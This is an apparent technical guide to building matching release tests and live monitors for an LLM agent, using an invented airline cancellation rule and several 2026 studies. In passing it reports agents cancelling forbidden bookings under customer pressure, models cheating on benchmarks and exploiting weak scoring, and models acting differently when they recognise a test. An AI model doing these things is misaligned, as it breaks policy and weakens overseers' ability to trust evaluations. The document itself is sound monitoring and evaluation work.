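Developers often choose which evaluator to run in production based on how much computing power it uses and how much delay it adds. OpenAI says its internal reasoning judge and related checks have used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the relevant content, and the reasoning judge then reviews it. The judge sometimes runs asynchronously to keep delays short for the user, and OpenAI says it can still intervene if it detects unsafe content.

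Such a chain misses every violation that its first step fails to select. If the small classifier selects 90% of violations and the judge catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. A release test that sent every conversation straight to the judge would report 90%. The test should either run the whole chain or report the loss at each step.

A faster check can be nearly as accurate as a slower one. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters scored 88.2 on policies supplied in the prompt, against 88.8 for a far larger model. But a different guard of similar size, also called AdaGuard (2026), was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a published score is weak evidence of how a small guard will perform on the airline's policy. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cut the average review time per task from 4.80 seconds with an LLM judge to 1.33 seconds. The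 trial recorded no policy violations with either guard, so it gives no evidence about which one misses more.

Giving the same model less time to reason can also change the check. In *SafePyramid*, rule disagreement with GPT-5.5 was higher on low reasoning effort than on the highest setting, by 3.9 percentage points for dependent rules and 15.7 points for new frameworks. The difference for single rules was small. The specification should therefore record the reasoning setting as well as the model's name.

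To measure the loss, the team can run the expensive judge and the cheap check on the same conversations and have people label the cases where they disagree. People should also label some cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong. Release-test transcripts contain many violations, which makes them useful for estimating how often violations are missed. But violations in production may be harder to recognise than those the testers invented, so the team also has to look for missed violations in live traffic. Live conversations are also better for estimating false alarms.

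A small random sample is unlikely to contain any of the missed violations. With the 0.8 threshold in the invented example, 40 violations remain among the 99,840 unflagged conversations each day. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has about a 67% chance of finding none. Even if the reviewer finds none, there could be as many as 300 missed violations, in which case the classifier would catch only 17% of violations instead of 60%.

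The reviewer can learn more by reading a larger share of the conversations that score just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 conversations score between 0.5 and 0.8, and they include 30 of the 40 missed violations. A reviewer who read 500 of them would find seven or eight of these violations on average, and each would count as four in the estimate. The sample still needs some low-scoring conversations, because Sandoval and Topcu found that missed violations often received confident "safe" verdicts.

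Once a team has checked an LLM judge against human labels, it can use the judge to label a larger sample than people could. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), an LLM was used to measure how often images and videos broke a policy, but only after the model and its prompt had met a quality standard on examples labelled by policy experts. The airline's labelled examples should include real duty managers with valid approvals. Otherwise, the team won't know whether the judge recognises unverified claims or flags anyone who mentions a job title.

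## Building tests and live controls for an LLM agent from one requirement

The airline's cancellation rule needs more than one of the forms described so far. One specification can hold them all if engineers build both checks from it in this order:

1. State the requirement, including its exceptions.
2. List the events and facts needed to decide whether a run broke it.
3. Choose a form for each part of the requirement.
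4. Derive the test oracle and the runtime monitor or live control from the same text.
5. Generate test conversations, including requests that the agent should grant.
6. Set the parameters for each stage.
7. Block the release if the two checks carry different versions of the specification.

### Stating the requirement and listing its events

The requirement should name the harm instead of a tool. "The agent must not misuse the cancellation tool" leaves out the rebooking tool, whereas "no booking becomes cancelled unless..." covers both. It should also settle boundary cases, such as whether a booking exactly 12 hours old still qualifies. Gaps can be found easily by having two people label a dozen awkward cases using only the written requirement. If they disagree on a case, the requirement needs another sentence to settle it.

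An engineer can list the events by taking each condition and asking which record would look different if the condition were false. For the airline, these records are logins and logouts from the chat and the app, and cancellations through any tool. The bookings database supplies the booking's owner, age and ticket class, whether the airline cancelled the flight, and what insurance the customer holds. The customer's reason for cancelling appears only in the chat, so that condition needs a judge.

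This step comes before choosing a form because missing events can rule a form out. For example, the login rule has to wait until the logs include logouts.

### Choosing a form for each part

Each part of a requirement should take the cheapest form that can express it.

| Form | What it can express | Main cost | Divergence it removes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract on a call | Conditions on one call and on stored facts | Finding every route to the action | Different rules; missed routes, if the contract is on the shared database operation | Build settings that switch it off; the code that stores the facts |
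| Temporal rule | Order, counts and deadlines | A parser for each log; staff who can read the notation | Different rules; different records, if both parsers produce the same events | Events missing from one log; when a session ends |
| Generated test property | Conditions on results that don't depend on the customer's private aims | Writing generators; running the agent many times | Different rules | Preconditions that hide cases; simultaneous events |
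| Judged policy | Meaning, tone and good faith | A model call per conversation; human labels | Different wording; different judges, if both stages use one model and prompt | Transcripts, thresholds, chance, updates by the model's provider |

Contracts, temporal rules and test properties usually return yes or no, so they have no threshold that could differ between the tests and the live controls. The airline can also combine these forms, using a temporal rule for the login, contract conditions for ownership and the fare, and a judge for the insurance reason, with generated customers to test all of them.

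### The airline rule as one file

The file below is illustrative. Both the airline and the format are invented.

```
# ILLUSTRATIVE
property: no-forbidden-cancellation
version: 8
requirement: >
  No booking becomes cancelled through the agent unless the
  customer is logged in, owns the booking and meets a fare condition.

events:
  login, logout               # from the chat and the app
  cancel_attempt, cancelled   # at the database, whichever tool is used
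facts:                        # from the database, never from the chat
  owner, age, ticket_class, cancelled_by_airline, insurance
judged:
  covers(insurance, reason)   # prompt: insurance-reasons.txt

values:
  free_window: 12 hours       # exactly 12 hours still qualifies

rule: at every cancel_attempt(customer, booking)
  ((not logout) since login)
  and owner = customer
  and ( age <= free_window
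        or cancelled_by_airline
        or ticket_class = business
        or covers(insurance, reason) )

release_test:
  live_control: off
  count: attempts
  cannot_decide: fail
live_control:
  on_violation: reject the call and name the failed condition
  cannot_decide: pass to staff
runtime_monitor:
  count: attempts and completed cancellations, separately
  cannot_decide: report separately
```

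Three programs use the `rule` block. The test oracle applies it to recorded test conversations, the live control applies it just before the database changes, and the monitor applies it to the live log. Suppose a logged-in customer asks to cancel her own economy booking 18 hours after making it. She has no insurance, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. The login and ownership conditions hold, but all four fare conditions are false. If the agent tries to cancel, the test fails, the live control rejects the call and the monitor records a forbidden attempt. Changing `free_window` changes the rule that all three programs apply.

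The last three blocks record the deliberate differences between testing and live use. A missing database field fails a release test, because engineers have time to investigate it, but if the field is missing while the agent is serving a live customer, a member of staff needs to take over.

The release test runs with the live control off because the control would keep the agent's mistakes out of the final database. A second, shorter run with the control on can show whether the control works and how the agent responds to a rejected call.

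### Generating conversations that test both sides of the rule

This rule depends on six yes-or-no facts: whether the customer is logged in, whether the booking is theirs, and whether each of the four fare conditions holds. These facts have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The rule allows cancellation in the 15 where the customer is logged in, owns the booking and meets at least one fare condition. Testing both the cancellation tool and the rebooking tool doubles the total to 128 cases, of which 30 are allowed.

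A language model can then write several simulated customers for each combination, such as one who asks politely and one who cites a confirmation email. Booking ages should include 11 hours 59 minutes, exactly 12 hours, 12 hours 1 minute, and some others between 12 and 24 hours.

The 30 allowed combinations let the test count valid requests that the agent refused, which the rule itself can't detect.

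The team should rerun the whole set after any change to the agent's prompt, even if the specification is unchanged. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. One model's score fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of whether answers cited their sources correctly.

### Blocking a release when the versions differ

Each check should attach the specification's version number and hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, to every verdict. Before a release, a script compares the hash in the test report with the hashes of the specification files that the live control and the monitor have loaded. The script should get those hashes from the running programs, because they may not be using the copy in the code repository.

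This would have caught the airline's original mistake. The test report would carry the hash of version 8, with its 12-hour window, while the operations team's monitor would still report version 7. The mismatch would stop the release until somebody updated the monitor.

For the judged condition, the hash should also cover the judge's prompt. Commey likewise treats versioned prompts and model identifiers as part of the minimum evidence for any evaluation. If a trained classifier acts as the live judge, its training labels will often be based on an older version of the policy, so the release should wait until the classifier is retrained unless the rule's owner signs an exception.

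The two checks can have matching versions and still give different verdicts, because a parser or build setting can differ. Before release, engineers should therefore also run both checks, using the production build, on a small fixed set of traces with known answers. The set should include a trace in which the agent cancels an 18-hour-old economy booking. If no agent has done this in testing, an engineer can write the trace by hand. Other useful traces include a login through the app, a cancellation through the rebooking tool, and a record with a missing field.

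### Microsoft's demonstration with a bank's agent

In June 2026, Microsoft released two open-source projects that cover much of this procedure. ASSERT generates tests from a written requirement and scores them, and Agent Control Specification (ACS) applies rules to a running agent. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) recommends running ASSERT to find failures, adding ACS controls to fix them, then running ASSERT again.

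Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how the testing tool uses a language model to expand the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit. ASSERT then generates test conversations from the list, runs the agent and records its tool calls. An LLM judge scores each trace and cites the behaviour behind its verdict. In Microsoft's own validation, the judges typically agreed with human annotators 80% to 90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

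Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) can check an agent at eight points, including before and after each tool call. According to the specification, the program that runs the agent sends ACS a full snapshot of the situation, and ACS returns a verdict such as "allow", "deny" or "escalate". If ACS fails, the verdict is "deny". ACS keeps no memory between calls, so Microsoft requires the snapshot to contain any history a rule needs. An airline using ACS would have to include the customer's login status in the snapshot and build the snapshot the same way in testing and production.

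Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) applies both tools to a bank's support agent. The agent was required to have verified authorisation before reading or changing data for any customer or account with a sensitive risk tier. It already had a correct, tested authorisation check, but only for deposit accounts. The services the bank added later for loans, brokerage and client records never called the check.

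The check covered fewer paths than the requirement did. Tests written for the deposit service would have kept passing. ASSERT found the gap because it generated conversations from the general requirement, which did not mention a particular service.

Microsoft compared the original agent, a version with a stronger prompt, and a version with an ACS rule that applied to every service. It then ran a similar comparison on a different problem, where users pressured the agent with unverified claims of authority. No data field distinguishes these requests from legitimate ones, so the ACS control was a classifier.

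| | Original agent | Stronger prompt | ACS control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation violations (72 prompts) | 8% | 6% | 0% (general rule) |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused (same prompts) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused (120 new cases on claimed authority) | 27% | 47% | 27% (classifier) |

All the cases are synthetic, and Microsoft says they illustrate the workflow and do not show how common such failures are in production. If the percentages refer to all 72 prompts, they represent only about six, four and zero violations, so the stronger prompt may have prevented just two. A judge whose verdicts differ from people's on one case in ten could easily produce that difference. The zero is more convincing because a fixed rule works the same way every time it runs.

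In the cases about claimed authority, the stronger prompt and the classifier both eliminated the observed violations, but the classifier was clearly better for legitimate customers. Microsoft says the classifier improved on wrongful refusals, but its rate only matched the original agent's. With the classifier, the agent still refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests, which would make it a poor one to deploy.

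### Whether Microsoft's test and live rule share a source

Microsoft's demonstration starts from one requirement, but its test and its live rule are separate texts. Microsoft's *Concepts* explains that ASSERT reads a plain-language description of the behaviour from a configuration file. ACS reads a different file, which points to rules written in Rego, a language for access policies. A developer writes both files, and neither tool generates the other's. Rerunning ASSERT after each change, as a regression test, connects the two files.

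The test judge and the Rego rule already differ in the published example. The judge distinguishes data that the agent returned after verified authorisation from data it returned without a check. The Rego rule, as Microsoft printed it, has no condition for authorisation. It denies any read whose result carries a sensitive risk tier and sends the user to a review portal. The live rule would therefore refuse a request from a customer with verified authorisation, even though the requirement allows it.

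The 72 prompts showed no wrongful refusals, so either they included no such customer or the judge accepted the portal as a reasonable answer.

The rule also treats a record with no risk tier as "standard". If the bank launched a mortgage service that left out the field or gave it another name, the rule would let the agent read every sensitive record in that service. That would recreate the gap the general rule was meant to close. ACS denies requests when it fails, but a missing field doesn't count as a failure because the rule supplies a default. The airline's file avoids this with its `cannot_decide` setting.

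The printed rule runs after the tool call. That is early enough to keep the data a read returns from reaching the model, but too late to stop a cancellation. Microsoft says the same test of the risk tier also covers actions, but actions would need a check before the call.

The code repository for Microsoft's *ASSERT* presents the tool as a remedy for manual test cases that "drift from the original intent". A hand-written live rule can drift in the same way, and a regression test detects this only if a test conversation includes a case where the rule and the original intent differ. If the agent refuses every forbidden request by itself, an outdated Rego rule never runs, so the test misses the drift.

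A team can bring its tests and live controls closer together by using ACS in the tests. ACS gives the same verdict whenever the rules and the snapshot are the same, provided any classifier it uses also returns the same result. The team could therefore run the live rules over recorded test conversations and use ASSERT's judge only for conditions that code can't decide. The required version field in the ACS file identifies the file format, so the policy's own version has to go in the metadata.

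### Translating a written policy into rules automatically

Language models can also write the rules, which removes much of the manual work from the procedure. Several 2026 systems do this, including two that used the *τ²-Bench* airline policy.

Zhang and colleagues, whose translated project plans appeared earlier, used one model call to turn the airline policy into 16 rules for refusing forbidden database changes. The rules gave the right answer on 32 of 33 hand-written cases. The one error involved the rule that customers can't pay for a flight change with a travel certificate.

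The rules blocked 33 calls in 100 conversations when used as a live control on an agent built on Qwen3-235B. Of those calls, 14 were forbidden cancellations. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%. For a smaller agent that rarely broke the policy, the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

No change that broke the rules got through, but the same rules were used to block changes and to count violations, so any violation they failed to describe would not be counted. Measured against the benchmark's prepared answers, which are a more independent standard, conversations with at least one wrong database change fell from 54 to 35 out of 100. Many of the remaining errors were permitted actions with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight.

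Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker setting, which blocked a forbidden call once, explained the reason, and let the agent repeat it. The agent repeated nine calls, and eight still broke the policy. In one conversation, the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent cancelled "as a goodwill gesture". A live control that only warns is therefore a poor choice for a rule that customers have reason to dispute.

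When the researchers translated the same document again, the new rules were right on only 28 of the 33 cases. They would also have blocked 10 of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's correct solutions, whereas the first set blocked none. The researchers had made two corrections to the first set, but these didn't affect the results on the 49 changes. The difference came from a stricter interpretation of the rules on basic economy tickets in the second translation. If the airline ran the translator once for the test and once for the monitor, it could create the divergence it wanted to avoid. It should translate once, review the result and load that same file at both stages.

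Checking a translation against recorded conversations may not reveal such errors. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated the airline policy ten times into Datalog, a logic language. They revised each version until it matched an LLM judge on every recorded decision, except where they ruled the judge's label wrong. They then used each version as a live control in 15 new conversations. Success rates ranged from 53% to 100%. Only three of the ten versions reached 100%, as did a hand-written version.

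In the five versions with detailed results, eight of 75 conversations failed, seven of them because the rules blocked a valid cancellation. The translations had set a condition for every cancellation: a covered reason, such as illness, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message. Under the policy, the reason matters only when the customer relies on insurance.

The recorded conversations in Palumbo and colleagues' study contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge labeled all three as violations. A rule that blocked every cancellation would therefore have matched the judge's labels perfectly. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so a shared misreading would have produced no disagreement.

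The airline could copy two of their other checks with little effort. They number every clause of the policy and require each rule to cite one, which exposes clauses that no rule covers and rules with no basis in the policy. They also have a model describe each rule in English without access to the original text, then compare the description with the clause it cites.

Coverage figures need the same caution. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into code. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues argue that their translation covers more of the policy because it blocks more runs. Even when the agent already had the hand-written safeguards, the new rules blocked 56% of runs on ordinary tasks.

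That is weak evidence of correct coverage. Across the experiments, the rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, including 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks. Two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change, fired 416 times each. A single rule against all changes would have scored higher, because the study measured blocking but not whether agents could still do their work. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired, 14 were missing from the policy text, so another model had copied them from the earlier researchers' code.

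Cedar, the rule language in that study, keeps no record of earlier calls. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates written instructions into rules that apply to the whole history of a run. In one example, a driving system must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before another tool uses it. Every call in the faulty run looked normal, but the validation step was missing. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

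However, VIGIL phrases its rules in terms of the events from a particular run. The same instructions could therefore become different rules for a test run and a live run, so a team would need to compare the rules as well as the instructions.

### Making tests and a guard's training data in one process

*AgentPolicyForge*, whose trained guard appeared in the previous section, starts from rule templates. For example, "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" might become "each transfer must not exceed $500". Each template has a verifier, a program that checks the same condition. A language model writes requests designed to break or obey the rule, and an agent that can't see the policy responds with tool calls. The system runs each call in a resettable test environment and labels whether it violates the rule.

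The process produced training data from 698 simulated settings and release tests from 254 others. Because the tests and the training data come from the same templates, they use the same definition of a violation. The guard also reads the policy text when it makes a decision, so the airline could change a limit without retraining the guard, although it might not apply the new limit reliably.

The process still has two evaluators, because both the verifier and an LLM judge label each call. The verifier could not decide 275 of the 3,311 released records. The judge disagreed with it on 191 of the remaining 3,036 (6%), almost always by being more lenient. Of the 1,095 calls that the verifier labeled as violations, the judge passed 180 (16%). Nobody has established which evaluator was right in every disagreement.

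The choice of labels may affect the finished guard. In familiar types of settings, a guard trained on the judge's labels let violations through in 8.2% of attack episodes and wrongly blocked 7.5% of harmless ones. With the verifier's labels, the figures were 11.4% and 6.5%. Each guard also trained on its own set of generated examples, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The release tests are probably easier than live traffic. They include only cases that the verifier could decide and where a human reviewer approved the judge's label, so they leave out many ambiguous cases. They also use the same ten families of rules as the training data. On conversations from a separate benchmark, the guard blocked something in 12 of 18 harmless runs.

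For the airline, the method works best on rules that code can check, but these rules have the least need for a trained guard. A verifier can check the 12-hour window, for example, but a live control could run the same code directly. *AgentPolicyForge* justifies training a guard on the grounds that many deployed policies exist only as text. But for a rule about unverified claims of authority, the airline would have no verifier to check the training labels and would need people to label the examples.

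## Choosing which checks to keep independent

When a release test and a monitor come from the same file, a mistake in that file affects both. Suppose the airline's policy also forbids cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown the first leg, but whoever wrote the rule file forgot this condition. A business-class passenger flies to Madrid, then persuades the agent to cancel the whole booking and refund it. The file lets any logged-in customer cancel their own business-class booking, so the release test passes the agent, the live control allows the call and the monitor records no violation. The version hashes match too, because every check loaded the same faulty file. The same risk applies to PObserve, which compares test and production logs with one P specification.

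The main objection to deriving the test and the monitor from a single source is that a mistake in the source can make both wrong. If two people write them separately, one might remember a condition that the other forgets. Suppose, for illustration, that each writer has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a rule. With a single source, there is a 5% chance that both checks are wrong. With two writers whose mistakes are independent, that chance falls to 0.05² = 0.25%, although the chance that at least one check is wrong rises from 5% to 9.75%.

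Some of this protection depends on luck. The monitor will flag the Madrid refund if it alone includes the forgotten condition, but if only the test includes it, the airline is protected only if a test conversation involves a part-flown trip. The airline's 12-hour and 24-hour rules were also separate versions, and nobody noticed the difference because nobody compared them. The objection is therefore strongest if specifications are often wrong, different writers make different mistakes, and somebody compares the results.

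### How often written rules are wrong

Researchers who monitor Java programs have long shared a set of formal rules for using Java's standard library. One rule requires a program to hold a lock while it loops over certain shared lists. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues tested 182 hand-written rules and 17 that software had inferred from recorded program runs. They monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects, inspected some of the violations and reported the apparent bugs to the projects' developers.

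About 83% of the 652 inspected violations of the hand-written rules were false alarms, as were 98% of the 200 inspected violations of the inferred rules. The rules did find real bugs, and developers fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 reported. But only 11 of the hand-written rules found a bug, while 21 were broken, always raised false alarms or could not find a bug. Earlier studies had used these rules mainly to measure how fast monitoring tools ran, which doesn't require correct verdicts.

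Three years later, Legunsen and colleagues removed the 21 faulty rules and tried the rest on 18 larger projects. About 86% of the violations were still false alarms.

These rates are a poor estimate for the airline. Many programs can break a general rule about a library without causing harm, whereas a company writes its cancellation policy for its own service. The study also examined only the violations that the rules reported, so it can't show how often a rule is too lenient. Excessive leniency is the more dangerous mistake when both checks share a single source, because neither raises an alarm. The 21 faulty rules do show that a bad specification can stay in use for years when nobody examines its verdicts.

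### Whether separate writers make separate mistakes

In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same requirements. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Estimates of how much this improves reliability usually assume the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

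The researchers asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides, using 15 mostly geometric conditions, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Before the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

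The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

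About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but computers round numbers, so comparing cosines can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of those cases.

The airline would have two versions of a rule, not 27. The published failure counts give these averages for a single program and for a pair:

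| | Inputs per million |
|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair fail | 13 |
| Both would fail if failures were independent | 0.4 |

When one program failed, a randomly chosen second program failed on the same input less than 2% of the time. Comparing their results would therefore have exposed about 98% of the failures, because the results must differ when only one program is right. One unusually bad program caused half of all the failures, but even without it, a comparison would have missed at most about 4%. Writing the programs separately gave substantial protection, even though pairs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

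Some pairs did much worse than the average. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California failed on all 323 of them. Two programs that failed on the same input in this experiment could still give different wrong answers, since each produced 241 results. A safety check often returns only pass or fail, so two checks that are wrong about the same trace give the same verdict, and comparing them can't reveal the error.

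Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found that failures overlapped. They gave the original requirements to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

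Using different languages and agents did not remove the overlap. In 146 pairs, the programs used different languages and both failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three, which reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. If the airline used models from two companies to write its rule, it should expect some of the same mistakes in both versions.

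Both experiments measured mistakes in turning one requirements document into code. If the airline's written requirement omits the first-leg condition, two programmers working from it will probably both leave the condition out. Writing the requirement in several formal languages doesn't solve this. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment with three specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote all three, so they were independent only in syntax.

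### Comparing two versions on purpose

In differential testing, engineers keep two versions of a rule, run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference. AWS does this for the rule language Cedar. Its engineers wrote the production code in Rust and a separate version in a language designed for mathematical proofs, then compared the two on random inputs. Brooker and Desai say the second version was written in Dafny. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes a version in Lean.

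Chakarov and colleagues used the same method to replace the AWS authorisation engine, which decides whether to allow requests to the company's cloud services and handles about a billion requests per second. The team worked out a specification from the old engine's code and documentation, wrote a new engine and proved that it followed the specification. The proof could not show that the specification matched the old engine, so the team also compared the two engines' decisions.

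| Stage | Inputs | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Early laboratory tests of the specification | Generated requests | 13 |
| New engine running in shadow mode | Live requests | 7 |
| Final version before launch | 10¹⁵ live requests | 0 |
| Old engine in shadow mode after launch | One month of live requests | 0 |

All seven differences found in shadow mode came from errors or gaps in the specification, not from the proofs or tools. For example, the team had ignored milliseconds in dates and times because policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine used milliseconds, so it sometimes made a different decision. A test and a monitor derived from the new specification would both have contained this mistake.

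At a billion requests per second, 10¹⁵ requests is about 12 days of traffic. The airline has far less data. If two versions of its rule differed on one cancellation in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cancellations for a 95% chance of finding the difference. Testing generated bookings near the rule's limits would be quicker. AWS also had to design its generated requests carefully, because the engine would have denied most purely random ones immediately, leaving much of the code untested.

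The AWS comparison used the old engine as the standard for correctness, so any mistake in it would have carried over to the new one. The airline's closest equivalent to an old engine is its record of the decisions human staff made before the agent took over. An engineer could run the rule file on a few thousand old cancellation requests and review every case where its result differed from the staff's decision. If staff had refused to refund part-flown trips, the missing condition would show up in those cases.

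### Tuning an agent until it passes

A second objection is that when an agent fails a release test, developers change its prompt or training and retest it until it passes. This removes violations that the test can detect but may leave the ones it misses. A monitor with the same blind spots then catches a smaller share of the remaining violations.

The numbers below are invented and refer to 100,000 live conversations. The test and the monitor use the same judge.

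| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the judge can detect | 90 | 5 |
| Violations the judge misses | 10 | 10 |
| Share of violations the shared monitor catches | 90% | 33% |

The monitor's reports fall by 94%, but actual violations fall by only 85%. A different judge that caught 80% of both kinds of violation would have looked worse before tuning, but afterwards it would catch 12 of the 15 remaining violations, compared with 5 for the shared judge. Its advantage would be even larger if tuning taught the agent to break the rule in ways that the shared judge misses.

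The results of a small experiment would fit this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. The findings, which peralice calls very tentative, don't show that developers had tuned the model against similar tests.

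Recent models also often recognise tests, so identical checks do not guarantee identical behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Models can also do worse in tests than in production. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was supposed to measure changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

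### Which properties need a second version

Building the test and the monitor from one source is the better default because it prevents accidental differences between them. A second version takes time to write and maintain, and somebody has to investigate each disagreement.

A second version is worth the effort when an overly lenient rule could cause serious harm that nobody outside the checks would notice. Customers usually complain if the agent wrongly refuses a cancellation, but a passenger may never learn that the agent revealed their travel plans to a stranger. A second version is therefore easier to justify for a privacy rule than for a cancellation rule.

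Developers should also keep a separate evaluator for any judged property that they tune the agent against. This matters less for a limit such as the 12-hour window, which ordinary code can check exactly. The airline might divide its properties like this:

| Property | Arrangement | Who supplies the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies follow the airline's style guide | One source | Nobody |
| Cancellations meet the fare conditions | One source, compared once with past staff decisions | Staff, through those decisions |
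| The agent never reveals one passenger's details to another | Two versions, compared continually | The privacy team |
| The agent does not give in to unverified claims of authority | One policy for the test and monitor, plus a separate judge | A supervisor who has handled such claims |

The main file should still supply the check for both the test and the monitor. The second version should run beside it on test and live traces, and any disagreement should go to a person. Using one version for the test and the other for the monitor would be a mistake, because the two would rarely process the same trace.

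For a property that developers tune against, the second evaluator should run only on the final release candidate and live traces. The developers shouldn't see which test conversations failed, or they may start tuning the agent to that evaluator too. If it finds a serious problem, they will need some details to fix it, and the team should then add test conversations that the developers haven't seen.

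The second writer should not have read the first version and should work from a different source. At the airline, a supervisor who has handled cancellations is a better choice than another engineer with the same written requirement. The supervisor can describe the rule in plain language and list awkward cases, including part-flown trips, with the correct answers. An engineer who did not write the first version can then turn this into code. A different language model can help with the coding, but it shouldn't be the only source of independence.

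When the two versions disagree, the policy's owner should decide which is right before anyone edits either one. If an engineer changes the second version to match the first, any mistake in the first will end up in both. An anchor set can also expose a shared mistake if the people who labelled it did not rely on the rule file.

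## Detecting divergence after release

Two checks that agree on the day of release can diverge later. The operations team may edit a threshold, a provider may update the judging model, or a new tool may give the agent another way to cancel bookings. The table lists four methods the airline can use to look for divergence, from cheapest to most expensive, and shows which of the five forms each can find.

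| Method | Rule | Paths | Records | Judge or prompt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare version identifiers | yes, unless two programs interpret one text differently | no | no | yes, unless the model changed under the same name | yes |
| Run the monitor on the release tests | if a test falls in the gap | if a test uses the missing path | only if the tests pass through live logging | if a test gets different verdicts | if a score falls between the thresholds |
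| Run the test oracle on live traces | if a sampled case falls in the gap | if a sampled case uses the missing path | if the oracle gets its facts from another source | if a sampled case gets different verdicts | if a score falls between the thresholds |
| Plant known violations | for the planted cases | for the planted cases | for the planted cases | for the planted cases | for the planted cases |

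### Comparing versions and replaying the release tests

After release, a scheduled job can repeat the release gate's version comparison every hour. It should also compare the threshold and the judging model's name. Where thresholds differ on purpose, each should match the value the specification gives for its stage. The job uses almost no resources, but it would not detect that the monitor does not cover the rebooking tool, because that gap can exist even when every version matches.

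The airline can also run the live monitor on its recorded release tests every night and send an engineer each case where the monitor's verdict differs from the test's. A good agent produces few violations, so the set should include recordings of older or weaker agents that broke the rule. Otherwise both checks will pass nearly everything and appear to agree.

If both checks read the stored test log, the replay can't reveal that they normally read different records. To find that problem, the airline has to run the test conversations through a copy of the production system so that the monitor receives its events from the usual logging code.

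A replay also covers only the situations in the test set. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe ProxyDrift, a Microsoft system that measures how far a test set departs from live traffic when engineers may not read users' messages. A language model inside the protected environment labels each request on characteristics such as intent, subject and expected output. Only the labels leave that environment. For each characteristic, ProxyDrift calculates an alignment score:

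a = 1 − d/d₀

Here d is the distance between the live and test distributions, and d₀ is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live traffic than a random shuffle. ProxyDrift combines the scores for 21 characteristics, giving more weight to those that experts consider important.

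The overall score can be high even when the tests miss a rare but dangerous category, so a list of the live categories that never occur in the tests is more useful for a safety check. If "rebooking by a travel agent" is on that list, the nightly replay can't show whether the two checks agree about it.

### Running the test oracle on live traces

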